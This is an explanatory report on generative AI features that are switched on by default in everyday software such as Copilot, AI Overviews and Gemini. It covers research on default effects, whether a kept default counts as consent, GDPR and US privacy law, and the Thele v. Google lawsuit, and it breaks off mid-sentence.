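# Generative AI switched on by default in everyday software: consent, safety and market feedback

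## What it means for AI to be on by default

Generative AI is software that writes text, makes images or carries out tasks on request. A generative AI feature is on by default when it is active for users who have made no choice about it. For example, a household might keep its letters and accounts in Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. After an overnight update, an assistant named Copilot appears beside a half-finished letter, perhaps about a medical bill, although nobody in the household asked for it. Copilot can read and summarize the letter and offer to rewrite it.

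Microsoft made that change for home subscribers in January 2025, along with a price rise. Subscribers could turn the assistant off in Word by clearing a checkbox labeled Enable Copilot. Tsai (2025), in *Opting Out of Microsoft 365’s Copilot AI*, cited the technology writer Ed Bott’s finding that Microsoft was still “working on adding” the checkbox to Excel, OneNote and PowerPoint. The phrase “on by default” fits the programs with the checkbox and those without it. It is a poor basis for a decision because it doesn’t specify how a person can get rid of the feature or what the feature does while it is on.

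### Five arrangements

A software maker can choose among five arrangements.

| Arrangement | If the user does nothing | If the user wants no AI | Closest product, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | No AI runs | Nothing to do | Copilot previews for home subscribers |
| Active choice | The user cannot go on without answering yes or no | Answers no | Google's planned AI controls for schools (a partial fit) |
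| On, with an off switch | AI runs | Changes a setting, and the feature goes away | Copilot in Word; Apple Intelligence |
| On, with only a workaround | AI runs | Takes a detour around it, often at some cost | AI Overviews in Google Search |
| On, with no way out | AI is present | Ignores it or leaves the product | Meta AI in WhatsApp |

Home subscribers received the finished version of Copilot without asking for it, but Microsoft leaves previews of upcoming Copilot features off by default. Office Watch's *How to Turn On Frontier in Microsoft 365* (2026) explains that subscribers who want to try these features have to turn on a program called Frontier themselves, one app at a time.

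Clear examples of active choice are scarce. The nearest is a plan that Google's education chief announced on November 3, 2026, in a post by Phillips (2026), *Designing responsible AI for learning*. Schools will get what Jiang (2026), in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*, calls an on/off switch, and administrators will soon have to decide whether to use the AI tools. But Google will preset the switch to off, so the tools will stay off if an administrator does nothing. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* that schools that restrict the tools will also lose Google Search, and their students will see a message that Search is unavailable. The choice also belongs to administrators rather than to the children who use the feature.

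Some AI features are much easier to turn off than others. Consumer Reports' *How to Turn Off AI Tools* lists the steps for each product. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs, has a single toggle in the settings. Samsung puts a toggle for each tool on one page. To turn off Copilot in Microsoft 365, a user has to clear a checkbox in each app and restart it. Someone with Windows 11 Home can uninstall the Copilot app, but Copilot will still show up in Word and Excel. Someone with Windows 11 Pro has to edit the operating system's configuration, which puts that product closer to the workaround row of the table. On a work computer, a systems administrator may control the setting. Google lets users turn off the AI writing tools in Gmail but not the similar ones in Docs and Slides. The arrangement therefore has to be identified for each feature, product and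 kind of user, because it can differ within a brand such as Copilot or Gemini (Google's family of AI models and the assistant built on them).

AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above Google's ordinary search results, are the clearest example of a default that users can only work around. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says they are a core feature of Search and that such features “cannot be turned off.” Users can instead select the Web filter after each search, which shows only links. In *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*, Corbett (2026) tried other workarounds. Adding “-ai” to a query removes the overview, but only for that query. Making the Web filter permanent in Chrome takes six steps, and it also affected features that have little to do with AI. Corbett no longer saw top news stories or the fact boxes drawn from Wikipedia,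 got fewer suggestions while typing, and could not use the search bar as a calculator.

WhatsApp offers adults less than that. Users can delete their chats with Meta AI, the assistant that WhatsApp's owner has built into the app, and the information they gave it. They cannot remove the assistant, as *Cómo quitar Meta AI de WhatsApp* (Medina, 2026) confirmed in late November. The one exception is that parents have been able to restrict Meta AI on teenagers' accounts since the end of September, according to *WhatsApp expands parental controls to teen accounts* (Mendes, 2026).

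How much an arrangement matters depends on what the feature does when nobody has touched it, so the table should not be read as a scale of intrusion. An adult on WhatsApp can leave Meta AI alone and never read anything it writes, even though WhatsApp provides no way around it. Google does provide a way around its AI answer, but a person who searches gets that answer first unless they act to avoid it.

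### Four things one switch may cover

A single setting can control up to four activities: showing AI output, reading the user's data, using that data for training, and acting for the user.

When a feature only shows output, the main question is whether the output is correct, followed by whether the reader wanted it there. The reader can at least see the output, doubt it and scroll past it.

It is harder to notice when an AI feature reads users' material. Since August 2026, students using Google Classroom, Google's software for assignments and coursework, have had a Gemini tab. Google explains that a prompt there can draw in an assignment's title, instructions and curriculum materials. This context improves the answer, but it also sends the material to an AI system, which raises the questions of who may see it and where it is processed. Both can change while users see little or no difference.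 From December 9, 2026, for example, Microsoft will enable Claude, Anthropic's AI models, inside Copilot for organizations in the UK, the EU and the neighboring EFTA countries that have not made a selection. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026), written for administrators, points out that this is “a data processing decision as well as an AI one,” because another company will now handle the organization's data. Processing for EU customers stays inside Microsoft's EU boundary, while press reports place processing for UK customers in the United States.

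Training on a user's text has longer-lasting effects than summarizing it. Once a company has used the text to train a model, it influences later versions, and opting out afterwards does not remove that influence. People also confuse training on data with having access to it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, notes in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that many AI tools by default collect data on how people interact with them and use it for improvement. It also warns that opting out of training does not stop a tool from having access to the data. People who opt out and believe their documents are now private have misunderstood the setting, quite possibly because of its wording.

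AI that acts for users carries a further risk, because a mistake can reach other people before the user knows of it. In *From “Surprise and Delight” to “Startle and Dismay”*, an essay from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, Raicu mentions an event app that booked AI-generated meetings for attendees. While a wrong summary wastes one reader's time, a wrong booking also commits another person, and somebody has to take responsibility for it and undo it. Microsoft has so far been more careful with AI that acts than with AI that shows or reads. Its tools for handing over whole tasks, such as Autopilot and Copilot Code, require early access through Frontier, an extra license, or both, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026).

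Software makers could give each activity its own default, and some partly do, but others put features that have little in common under one setting. Turning off Gmail's broad Smart Features setting disables nearly everything related to AI, and Consumer Reports found that it also disables the spelling and grammar check. A user who only wants to keep an AI from reading their mail has to give up a tool that most people would not think of as AI.

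### From 2023 to late 2026

Software had uninvited assistants before generative AI. Clippy, an animated paperclip that offered help with letters, was the default assistant in Office 97. Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001 and removed it in Office 2007. Office Watch's *Clippy at 30* (2026) compares Clippy's behavior with the way Copilot now pops up in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook.

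In 2023, Google showed AI answers in Search only to users who had joined an experiment, the Search Generative Experience. That September, Microsoft began adding a Copilot button to the Windows 11 taskbar through an ordinary update. On May 14, 2024, Google moved AI Overviews into regular Search. 9to5Google (2024) reported the same day that users could not simply turn them off and that the Web filter was on its way. By June, Google was telling users that leaving the experiment “will not disable all AI Overviews.”

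Phones and office suites followed within a year. When Apple released Apple Intelligence in October 2024, owners had to turn it on. In January 2025, Apple began turning it on through a system update, and Microsoft added Copilot to home subscriptions to Microsoft 365. The trend continued despite some retreats, such as Microsoft's 2024 postponement of Windows Recall, a tool that takes regular snapshots of the screen. In September 2026, *I hate having Gemini in Google Messages* (Ellis, 2026) explained how to hide the Gemini button in Google's texting app. By then, the assistant was already in Gmail, Chrome and Drive.

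The direction first visibly changed in schools. Google had previously enabled Gemini in Classroom automatically only for students aged 18 and over. Google (2026) announced a wider rollout, starting on the web on August 10 and on phones a week later, and told administrators that the new tab was on by default "for teachers and students of all ages." More than 150 million people use Classroom, according to SmarterArticles' *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026). Within weeks, New York City and Los Angeles had barred many or all of their pupils from using generative AI. On November 3, 85 days after the rollout began, Google announced that the tools would be "entirely off" for schoolchildren's accounts unless an administrator enabled them.

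Nothing comparable has happened in Search for adults. In early 2025 Google said AI Overviews had more than a billion users. By mid-2026 it was reporting more than 2.5 billion a month, according to TechSpot, and another billion for AI Mode, its chatbot-style version of search. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer from August, still gives the lower figure of over 2 billion. Since nobody can switch the feature off, a person who scrolls past the overview to get to the links presumably counts as a user, so these figures measure reach and don't show how many people would have chosen the feature.

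### Why makers switch features on

Companies most readily describe these features as useful. Google wrote in its 2024 post *Make back to school season easier with these AI features* that it launched AI Overviews “to help you find information more easily.” In October 2026, Microsoft (2026) said its latest Copilot features help people “be more productive and efficient in the apps they use.” Usefulness is a reason to build a feature, but it does not explain why the feature should be on by default, since users could turn it on themselves.

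Turning a feature on by default helps people discover it, which matters because those who most need help are often the least likely to look for it in a settings menu. Steven Sinofsky, who ran the design team for Office 97, later explained that Office had become so complicated that every workplace relied on a resident expert who knew how Word really worked. Clippy, the paperclip assistant, was supposed to be that expert. The case for default help is weaker for other users. Office Watch recalls that Clippy offered the same tips to a temp on the first day and to someone with 20 years of Word experience.

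Google also gives a technical reason for not offering an off switch in Search. "Search and AI are deeply integrated," Chris Phillips, its vice president for education, told the New York Times, as quoted in ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). But according to the same report, the Los Angeles school district, which has half a million students, removed AI Overviews from searches on its devices over a weekend in mid-November, probably with a third-party tool, and Fairfax County in Virginia has reportedly built plug-ins that do the same. An academic writing in CNA's *I don't want AI in my online search* (2026) also thinks it is technically possible to disable the answers. Google may be right that AI is used throughout the ranking of results, but the overview can be hidden without removing AI from the ranking. In NPR's *Why is Google cutting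 off Search from AI-free schools* (2026), Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google until 2022, offered a different explanation, which is that an off switch would be evidence that the two products are separable, something Google has been denying in court. The antitrust experts NPR consulted were not entirely convinced but did not dismiss the idea.

Competition and return on investment come up less often in what companies tell their users. *How to Turn off AI Summaries With Google Search's 'Web' Filter*, by a Tech.co journalist, presents AI Overviews as Google's response to OpenAI and Perplexity, whose products answer questions directly. The financial motive is easier to trace in Microsoft's billing. Microsoft charges for Autopilot, Copilot Code and the related tool Cowork according to use. ChangePilot reports that Microsoft will make all three visible to employees who have a Copilot license by the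 end of January 2027, and that administrators have until then to set a policy for the resulting access requests. Each employee who notices the button and asks for access could bring in revenue, but this is an inference from how the billing works, and Microsoft talks about productivity in its own announcements.

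## How many people keep a default setting

Switching a feature on by default brings in many users only if they leave it on, and usually most do. The default effect is the difference in how many people end up with an option because someone preselected it. Its size varies so much between contexts that a figure from one is a poor guide to another.

### Why people stay

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep a default. Changing it takes effort, the default implies advice, and people tend to treat the present state as the reference point. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls these reasons ease, endorsement and endowment.

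Changing a default in software can take effort, as with Copilot, which has a separate checkbox in each app. A person also has to decide whether a feature is worth having, and can avoid that work by accepting the default.

People tend to assume that whoever chose a default thought it was good for them. A user may suppose, for example, that Apple or Microsoft would switch on only what it recommends. This implied advice has less effect when people doubt the intentions of whoever chose the default. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, in which about six in ten had little confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The implied advice is therefore probably weaker for an AI assistant than for a spelling checker.

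People judge a change against what they have now, their reference point, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. This loss aversion can work for or against a default. On a new phone with AI already running, turning it off feels like giving something up. For someone who has used Word for 20 years, the familiar program is the one without Copilot, so loss aversion probably works against an overnight update that adds it, until the user gets used to the new version.

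Software users may also keep a default because they never notice there is a choice. An organ donation form with a preselected answer at least shows people the question, but a software update may not.

### Pensions and other experiments

The best-known evidence comes from American workplace pensions. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees hired before and after automatic enrollment was introduced for a 401(k), a retirement plan that employees pay into from their wages. After the change, new employees were enrolled unless they opted out. Jachimowicz and colleagues report that this made employees 50% more likely to participate.

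The default also set how much new members paid into the plan and where the money went, and a substantial fraction kept both settings. Few employees hired earlier, who had to choose for themselves, had picked that combination. Madrian and Shea did not assign people at random, but it seems unlikely that the later hires simply preferred what the earlier ones had avoided. Madrian and Shea attribute the behavior partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

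Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in with opt-out. On average, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

Results varied widely around the average. Preselection raised uptake in 46 of the 58 comparisons, made no statistically significant difference in ten, and lowered it in two. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance in who took part. Effects were larger for consumer purchases, the category closest to software, perhaps because people hold those preferences less firmly.

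Defaults also had larger effects when they conveyed advice or looked like the status quo. The effort of opting out made no measurable difference, but this is weak evidence about software. Few of the studies deliberately varied effort, so two raters had to judge from each study's design how much it played a part. In real systems, the effort varies widely. Chile, for example, used to let people refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box, then began requiring a notarized statement.

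The time people take to decide also matters. In four experiments, *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found that preselecting an option had the most influence when people decided quickly, and gave it little or no advantage when they took longer. Someone who has opened Word to finish a letter is unlikely to think long about a Copilot checkbox, so defaults in everyday software may well be among the stronger ones.

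### Telling inattention from preference

People may keep a default because they like it or because they have never thought about it, and a large default effect does not show which. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, designed a field experiment to separate the two explanations. They recruited US desktop users through Prolific, an online survey panel, and recorded their searches with a browser extension. The final sample was 1,461 people, nearly all of whom used Google.

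In one study, a group of Google users had to choose their default search engine and got step-by-step help with setting it. Only 1.2% moved to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Cooper and Arnao (2026), in *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services*, cite similar evidence from the European Union, where mandatory choice screens cut the market shares of Google Search and Chrome by less than 2%. Most people who use Google evidently prefer it, or think they do. Among the study's Bing users, 14% moved to Google when asked, although that was only about five people out of 32.

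Another group of Google users could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody told them to switch back afterwards. Among those who took the money, Bing's share of searches was still 66% after a week and 46% after two months. Allcott and colleagues asked some of the people who had kept Bing why. Of these, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing.

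A third group was paid to use Bing for two weeks and then had to make an active choice. Among those who met the conditions for payment, Bing's share of searches at the end of the experiment was 35%, compared with 46% in the group that never had to choose again. People who accept two weeks of Bing may already like it more than people who accept two days, which would tend to raise the third group's share, yet its share was lower. Some people in the unprompted group were therefore probably using Bing only because it was the default.

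To put a number on this, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model in which some users never pay attention to the setting. In simplified form:

share who leave the default = (1 − φ) × S

Here φ is the fraction who never pay attention, and S is the share of everyone else who think the alternative is better by enough to bother switching. They estimated φ at 34% and found the effort of switching itself to be negligible. If the same fraction applied to an AI feature, about a third of users would keep it even if every user preferred it gone. This is an illustration, not a forecast. The participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall, and the study covered only desktop search. People would presumably pay more attention to an assistant that interrupts them than to a search setting, and less to one that reads files in the background.

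The experiment also supports switching features on by default. Of the people who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it, compared with 1.2% of those who chose without a trial. Many said it was better than they had expected. People cannot always tell whether they would like something they have never used, and a default lets them try it. But it can also leave them with something they dislike. When Allcott and colleagues simulated making Bing the default in every browser, its market share rose by 39 percentage points, but the average user was worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year because many people who strongly preferred Google would have stayed on Bing.

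### What is known about AI features

The most direct evidence would be the share of people who turn an AI feature off when it is on by default, or turn it on when it is off by default. AI Overviews has no off switch, so it has no opt-out rate. Microsoft is best placed to count opt-outs from Copilot in Word, and Apple is best placed to count them for Apple Intelligence.

Outside researchers can still test whether users miss a feature by removing it. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports such a test with 1,065 American Chrome users. For two weeks, a browser extension hid AI Overviews from one group and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space, while another group saw Google as usual. In both groups, over 95% noticed no change or were unsure. The two groups also gave Google Search almost the same ratings. According to the trade publication PPC Land,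 a June revision of the paper describes the differences in satisfaction, perceived quality and ease of finding information as “precisely estimated nulls.”

Their behavior did differ. Agarwal and Sen wrote in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, that showing an overview reduced clicks on ordinary links to other sites by 39.8%. An AI feature can evidently change what people do even if they don't notice when it is missing or rate the service any differently. Many people who see AI Overviews may be nearly indifferent to them, at least over two weeks on a desktop computer.

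People will make an effort to escape a default if it gets in their way enough. For a third group in the experiment, the extension sent all searches to Google's AI Mode. More of them dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get around it. Those who completed the final survey rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale than people with ordinary Google. The real gap may be wider, since those who disliked AI Mode most were probably the first to leave.

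Surveys show more division than these experiments might suggest. Verasight's *What people want from AI search summaries* reports the answers of 1,509 US adults, weighted to match the population, from July and August 2025. If Google let them turn the summaries off, 25% said they would keep them on for all searches, 28% would turn them off for some and 22% would turn them off for all. The remaining 25% were not sure. These are stated intentions, and the evidence on inertia suggests that fewer people would change the setting. The largest group wanted the summaries off for only some searches, which a single on/off switch would not allow.

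It is easier to measure how many people use an AI feature than how many want it. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 60% of US adults said they read AI summaries in search results, 30% said they did not and 10% were unsure. Like Google's own user counts, these figures don't show how many people would choose the feature. The same survey found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. That shows demand for AI in office work, but using ChatGPT to draft a report is not the same as asking for Copilot to appear in Word.

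A self-selected poll produced a much more lopsided figure. Search Engine World's *It's Official, Users HATE AI Search! 90% Want to Turn it Off* reports that 90% of nearly 200,000 voters in a poll by DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promotes itself on privacy, did not want AI in search. The large number of votes does not make the voters representative. TweakTown's *'AI should be a choice. Here's where you stand'* points out that DuckDuckGo's users are skeptical by nature and that Google's users would probably answer quite differently. The poll is evidence that some people object strongly, but it should not be used to estimate how many.

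### One billion users and two defaults

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on the default. Suppose a program has one billion users and adds an AI feature. If the feature is off by default, 5% turn it on. If it is on by default, 90% leave it on, including everyone who would have turned it on themselves.

The users then fall into three groups. Fifty million want the feature enough to turn it on, and 100 million dislike it enough to turn it off. The other 850 million leave the setting alone in either case, so they get whatever the maker chose. An active choice would make them answer, but their answers cannot be inferred from either the 5% or the 90%.

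| Arrangement (all numbers invented) | People with the feature |
|---|---|
| Off by default | 50 million |
| Active choice, if 20% of the 850 million say yes | 220 million |
| Active choice, if 80% of the 850 million say yes | 730 million |
| On by default | 900 million |

Changing the default from off to on multiplies the number of people with the feature on by 18, even though nobody's wishes have changed. If the feature runs once a day for each of them, daily runs rise from 50 million to 900 million. The actual increase in runs would probably be smaller, because people who seek out a feature tend to use it more than people who have it by default.

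The 85-point gap in this example is also far larger than the 27-point average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found. A 27-point gap would raise uptake from 5% to 32%, or 320 million people, which is still more than six times as many as under opt-in.

### What a kept default says about preference

A changed setting is better evidence of what people want than an unchanged one. People who turn a feature off have noticed it, found the switch and cared enough to use it, so the opt-out rate is roughly the minimum share of users who don't want it. Likewise, when a feature is off by default, the opt-in rate is roughly the minimum share who do want it. Both estimates assume that the switch controls only that feature. Gmail's Smart Features switch controls several, and some people may keep it on only for the spelling check.

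People who leave a feature on may like it, be indifferent to it, dislike it mildly or not know it is there. A 90% retention rate therefore doesn't show that 90% of users want the feature, and whether it amounts to legal consent is a separate question. If people know about the feature and can easily turn it off, the rate is evidence that most of them don't find it bad enough to act. Even that may be too much to infer for a feature that works in the background.

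To learn more, a maker can let people use the feature for a while and then require them to choose, with neither answer preselected. This avoids the effects of inattention and inexperience, although the answers will reflect any liking the trial itself created. The result can also differ from that of asking on the first day. When Allcott and colleagues simulated a delayed choice of this kind, with Bing as every browser's initial default, Google's market share fell by 15 percentage points and users were about as well off as before. With a choice screen at installation, Bing gained only 1.3 points.

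## Whether leaving a setting alone counts as consent

Even if 90% of users keep a feature, that alone does not mean they have consented to it. Consent is a permission that changes what others may do. For example, asking a friend to check the spelling in a letter gives the friend permission to read it, while a stranger who read it without permission would wrong the writer.

Software needs users' consent for only some of what it does. Microsoft can redesign a toolbar without asking every user, and adding a button that does nothing until somebody presses it is not very different. Consent matters more when the software reads a user's private documents, trains on them or sends messages in the user's name, because doing any of these without permission would ordinarily wrong the user.

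### Silence as agreement

Most accounts of consent in ethics require that a person know what they are agreeing to, be free to refuse, and do something that expresses agreement. A user who leaves a setting alone seems to fail the last condition by definition.

Defenders of tacit consent reply that silence can be an act of consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons gave a well-known example in *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976). The chair of a company board announces that the next meeting will move to another day and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, and by staying silent everyone present agrees. Their silence counts because they understood the question, had a moment to object, and could have done so easily without suffering for it.

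A software maker could copy these conditions by telling every user two weeks ahead that an assistant will start reading the documents they open, explaining what happens to the text, and putting a working "No thanks" button in the same message. Someone who read the message, understood it and did nothing would arguably have agreed.

Updates that switch on AI rarely come this close to consent. Notice is often the weakest part, and people can't agree by staying silent to a feature they haven't noticed. Hardly anyone in Agarwal and Sen's experiment noticed that AI Overviews had disappeared. Users also have no time to object if the assistant is already running when they first see it. They may have no way to turn it off, as was first the case with Copilot in Excel, or they may lose another service by refusing, as schools lose Google Search.

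The chair of a meeting can see who is in the room, but even with an ideal notice, a software maker cannot easily tell whether a user read and accepted the message or closed it unread. If about a third of users never pay attention to a default, as Allcott and colleagues estimated in their search-engine experiment, a maker that treated every silence as consent would be wrong about those users.

Makers can also argue that most users would have said yes if asked, but predicting that someone would agree is no substitute for asking them. The prediction may be right, and the same experiment showed that people sometimes come to like what they would not have chosen. Surgeons rely on such predictions when a patient is unconscious and cannot answer, but Microsoft can ask someone who has Word open.

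### Consent under the GDPR

European law takes much the same view of silence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets an organization process such data only on one of six legal bases, including consent. Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)* explains that Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or another clear affirmative action. Recital 32, part of the explanatory preamble, states that “silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity” do not constitute consent, according to the text reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*.

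The leading case concerned Planet49, a German company that ran an online lottery. People who wanted to enter were shown a pre-ticked box that allowed cookies for advertising its partners' products. A federation of German consumer organizations sued. On October 1, 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that a box the user must untick to refuse does not produce valid consent. Pressing the button to enter the lottery was not enough either, because consent has to be specific to the cookies, according to the court's summary, *Storing cookies requires internet users’ active consent* (2019).

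The court's reasoning was partly about evidence. HSF Kramer's *Cookie consent clarity* (2019) reports the court's view that nobody could objectively establish whether someone who left the tick in place had consented, because they might have ignored the message. The court therefore did not need to know how many people overlook a ticked box.

An AI feature that is already on gives the user even less notice than Planet49's pre-ticked box, which appeared on the page. If consent is a company's only legal basis for reading someone's documents, it therefore cannot start reading them until that person has said yes.

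Consent must also meet the other conditions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains them in a short guide, *Consent under GDPR* (2026). A company that wants to use personal data for several purposes should ask about each separately, and "improving user experience" is too vague to count as a purpose. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. In one of the guide's examples, a photo-editing app asks for the user's location and for permission to show behavioral advertising. Neither is necessary for editing photos, so the app must still let people edit if they refuse.

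These conditions would be hard to meet with a switch like Gmail's Smart Features, because someone who turns it on for the spelling check has not clearly agreed to have an AI summarize their mail.

### Why companies choose another legal basis

Companies can avoid these problems by not relying on consent. The GDPR does not rank the legal bases, and each company has to identify the one that fits, as the EDPB (2024) noted in Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Most software makers have two alternatives to consent.

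| Legal basis | What the user must do first | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Agree by a clear act | The user can refuse or withdraw without detriment |
| Contract | Enter into the contract | Covers only processing that the contract makes necessary |
| Legitimate interests | Nothing | The company must pass a three-step test, and the user can object |

Contract works well as a legal basis when a user asks for something. A person who presses “Summarize” has requested a service that requires processing the document. Contract works less well for an assistant that reads documents before anyone has asked. In a 2023 case about Meta's advertising, the Court of Justice held that this basis applies only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the service. A company can write an assistant into its terms and charge for it, as Microsoft did with Copilot in its home subscriptions. But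 subscribers can still write a letter in Word with Copilot turned off, which suggests that Copilot isn't indispensable to Word.

Legitimate interests are therefore a more natural legal basis than consent for a feature that is on by default, because the user does not have to do anything. The company must identify a lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary to achieve it, and check that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

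Opinion 28/2024 applies this test to AI. An assistant that helps users can pass the first step. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* reports that the EDPB gave a conversational agent as an example of a potentially beneficial service. Necessity is harder to show. If a summary tool works just as well when it reads only the email on the screen, the company has no good reason to process the whole mailbox.

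The last step depends heavily on what people can reasonably expect. Gmail users have long known that software scans their mail for spam, but that doesn't mean they expect a language model to read it for other purposes. A company can improve its position with safeguards. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* mentions pseudonymization, which replaces names and other identifiers, and an unconditional opt-out from the outset. The opinion also suggests waiting a reasonable period between collecting training data and using it, so that people have time to exercise their rights. Notice, time and an easy way to opt out are the conditions that might turn silence into tacit consent, and they also serve as safeguards when a company does not claim to have consent.

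CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* concludes that legitimate interests cannot be the "by default" basis for training and using AI models. This means that a company has to pass the legitimate interests test each time, not that the legal bases are ranked. The opinion is guidance for regulators and does not approve any particular product.

### What the user can still demand

Under Article 21, people have a right to object when a company processes their data on the basis of legitimate interests. They must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company may continue if it has compelling reasons that override those grounds. The right is absolute only for direct marketing, so the unconditional opt-out in the EDPB's opinion goes beyond what Article 21 requires. The company must also bring the right to people's attention clearly and separately from other information, so a sentence deep in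 a privacy policy isn't enough.

Article 25 requires a company to set up its product so that, by default, it processes only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data the company collects, how far it processes them, how long it keeps them and who can access them.

Article 25 does not ban switching AI on by default. What it allows depends largely on how the company defines the purpose. The software has to read every email if the purpose is to have summaries ready in advance, but not if the purpose is to summarize an email when the user asks. Article 25 is most useful for separating activities that a maker has put under one setting. An assistant may need the text of a letter to suggest a better sentence, but it does not need to keep that letter for training, so it is hard to justify turning on the training setting by default, even where the assistant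 is on.

Consent can still be necessary when the data is sensitive. Article 9 gives extra protection to data about health, religion and other sensitive subjects, and a legitimate interest is not enough to process it. A company needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. An assistant that reads a letter about a medical bill may well be processing health data, and its maker cannot know in advance which letters contain such data.

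The other rule comes from the ePrivacy Directive, which was at issue in Planet49. Software generally needs consent to read information stored on a device unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. The court held that the ban on preticked boxes applies whether or not the data are personal, because the directive protects the user's equipment from intrusion. The best-known disputes are about cookies, but the same argument could apply to an assistant that starts reading files on a laptop after an update the user didn't request.

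### The digital omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed changing some of these rules in its “digital omnibus,” a package of amendments to several digital laws. The main proposal for AI was a new Article 88c of the GDPR. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, the article would clarify when a company may rely on legitimate interests to develop and use AI. In return, people would get more information and an unconditional right to object.

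That proposal would give companies certainty and users a stronger right than Article 21 gives them now. But *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides, summarizes a joint opinion in which the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor saw no need for the new rule. They also wanted a clearer scope for a planned exception that would let AI systems process sensitive data that turn up incidentally. By April 2026 the member states opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

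That headline went too far, because rejecting a new article leaves the existing legal basis in place, as the governments' negotiating position of October 21, 2026 confirms. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that companies could still train AI on personal data under Article 6 where they have a legitimate interest, and people could still object. Rudl calls this legal basis shaky. The position also keeps the current definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the position retains the exception for sensitive data in developing and operating AI, with added safeguards.

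None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can't negotiate until then. A company deciding on a default in December 2026 must follow the existing rules. If the final text drops the Commission's unconditional right to object, users will have only the weaker right in Article 21.

### Notice and choice in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Its traditional approach, called notice and choice, lets a company describe its practices in a privacy policy and treats continued use of the product as acceptance. Few people may read the policy, and the only way to refuse may be to stop using the product. California and other states have added rights, such as opting out of certain uses of data.

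The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 its staff warned that quietly changing terms of service could be both, such as when a company starts training AI on customers' data and discloses this only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy. The FTC had brought a case on similar grounds in 2004 against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, for applying a changed privacy policy to information it already held.

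The warning leaves room for a company whose terms were broad from the beginning, because it can switch on a new AI feature without changing them. Courts give weight to what a contract permits. Cooley's *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action* (2026), an announcement from Google's own lawyers, reports that a federal judge found Google's contract allowed it to end a free version of Google Apps that some users had had since 2006, and that doing so was not unfair under California law. The case is only a loose guide, because taking away a free product differs from letting an AI read people's mail. But it shows that users who object to a change may have to argue against terms they accepted years earlier. Separate rules on misleading design can also apply.

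### The dispute over Gemini in Gmail

The most direct American test of an AI default is *Thele v. Google*, a proposed class action filed in California in November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that people had to opt in to Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet until about October 10, 2025, when Google secretly turned it on for everyone. Thomas Thele, one of the plaintiffs, says he neither turned on the setting nor received notice of the change, according to the National Law Review. The proposed class covers people in the United States with Google accounts. The plaintiffs rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretapping law, and on other laws about stored messages and access to computer data.

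Google disputes this account. That November, it told reporters that it had not changed anyone's settings and did not use Gmail content to train Gemini. In court, it argued more narrowly that the plaintiffs had not alleged that “any specific communication of theirs was ever accessed,” as quoted in Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026).

Judge Noel Wise dismissed the complaint on July 7, 2026. To sue in a federal court, plaintiffs must show a concrete injury, and Wise found only claims about what Gemini could do with their data. The plaintiffs had not seen their data used in targeted advertisements or personalized suggestions, for example. Wise also ruled that they could not seek an order to stop the practice, because they could “eliminate any risk of future harm by disabling the feature,” as quoted by Vivian Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends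 companies in such cases.

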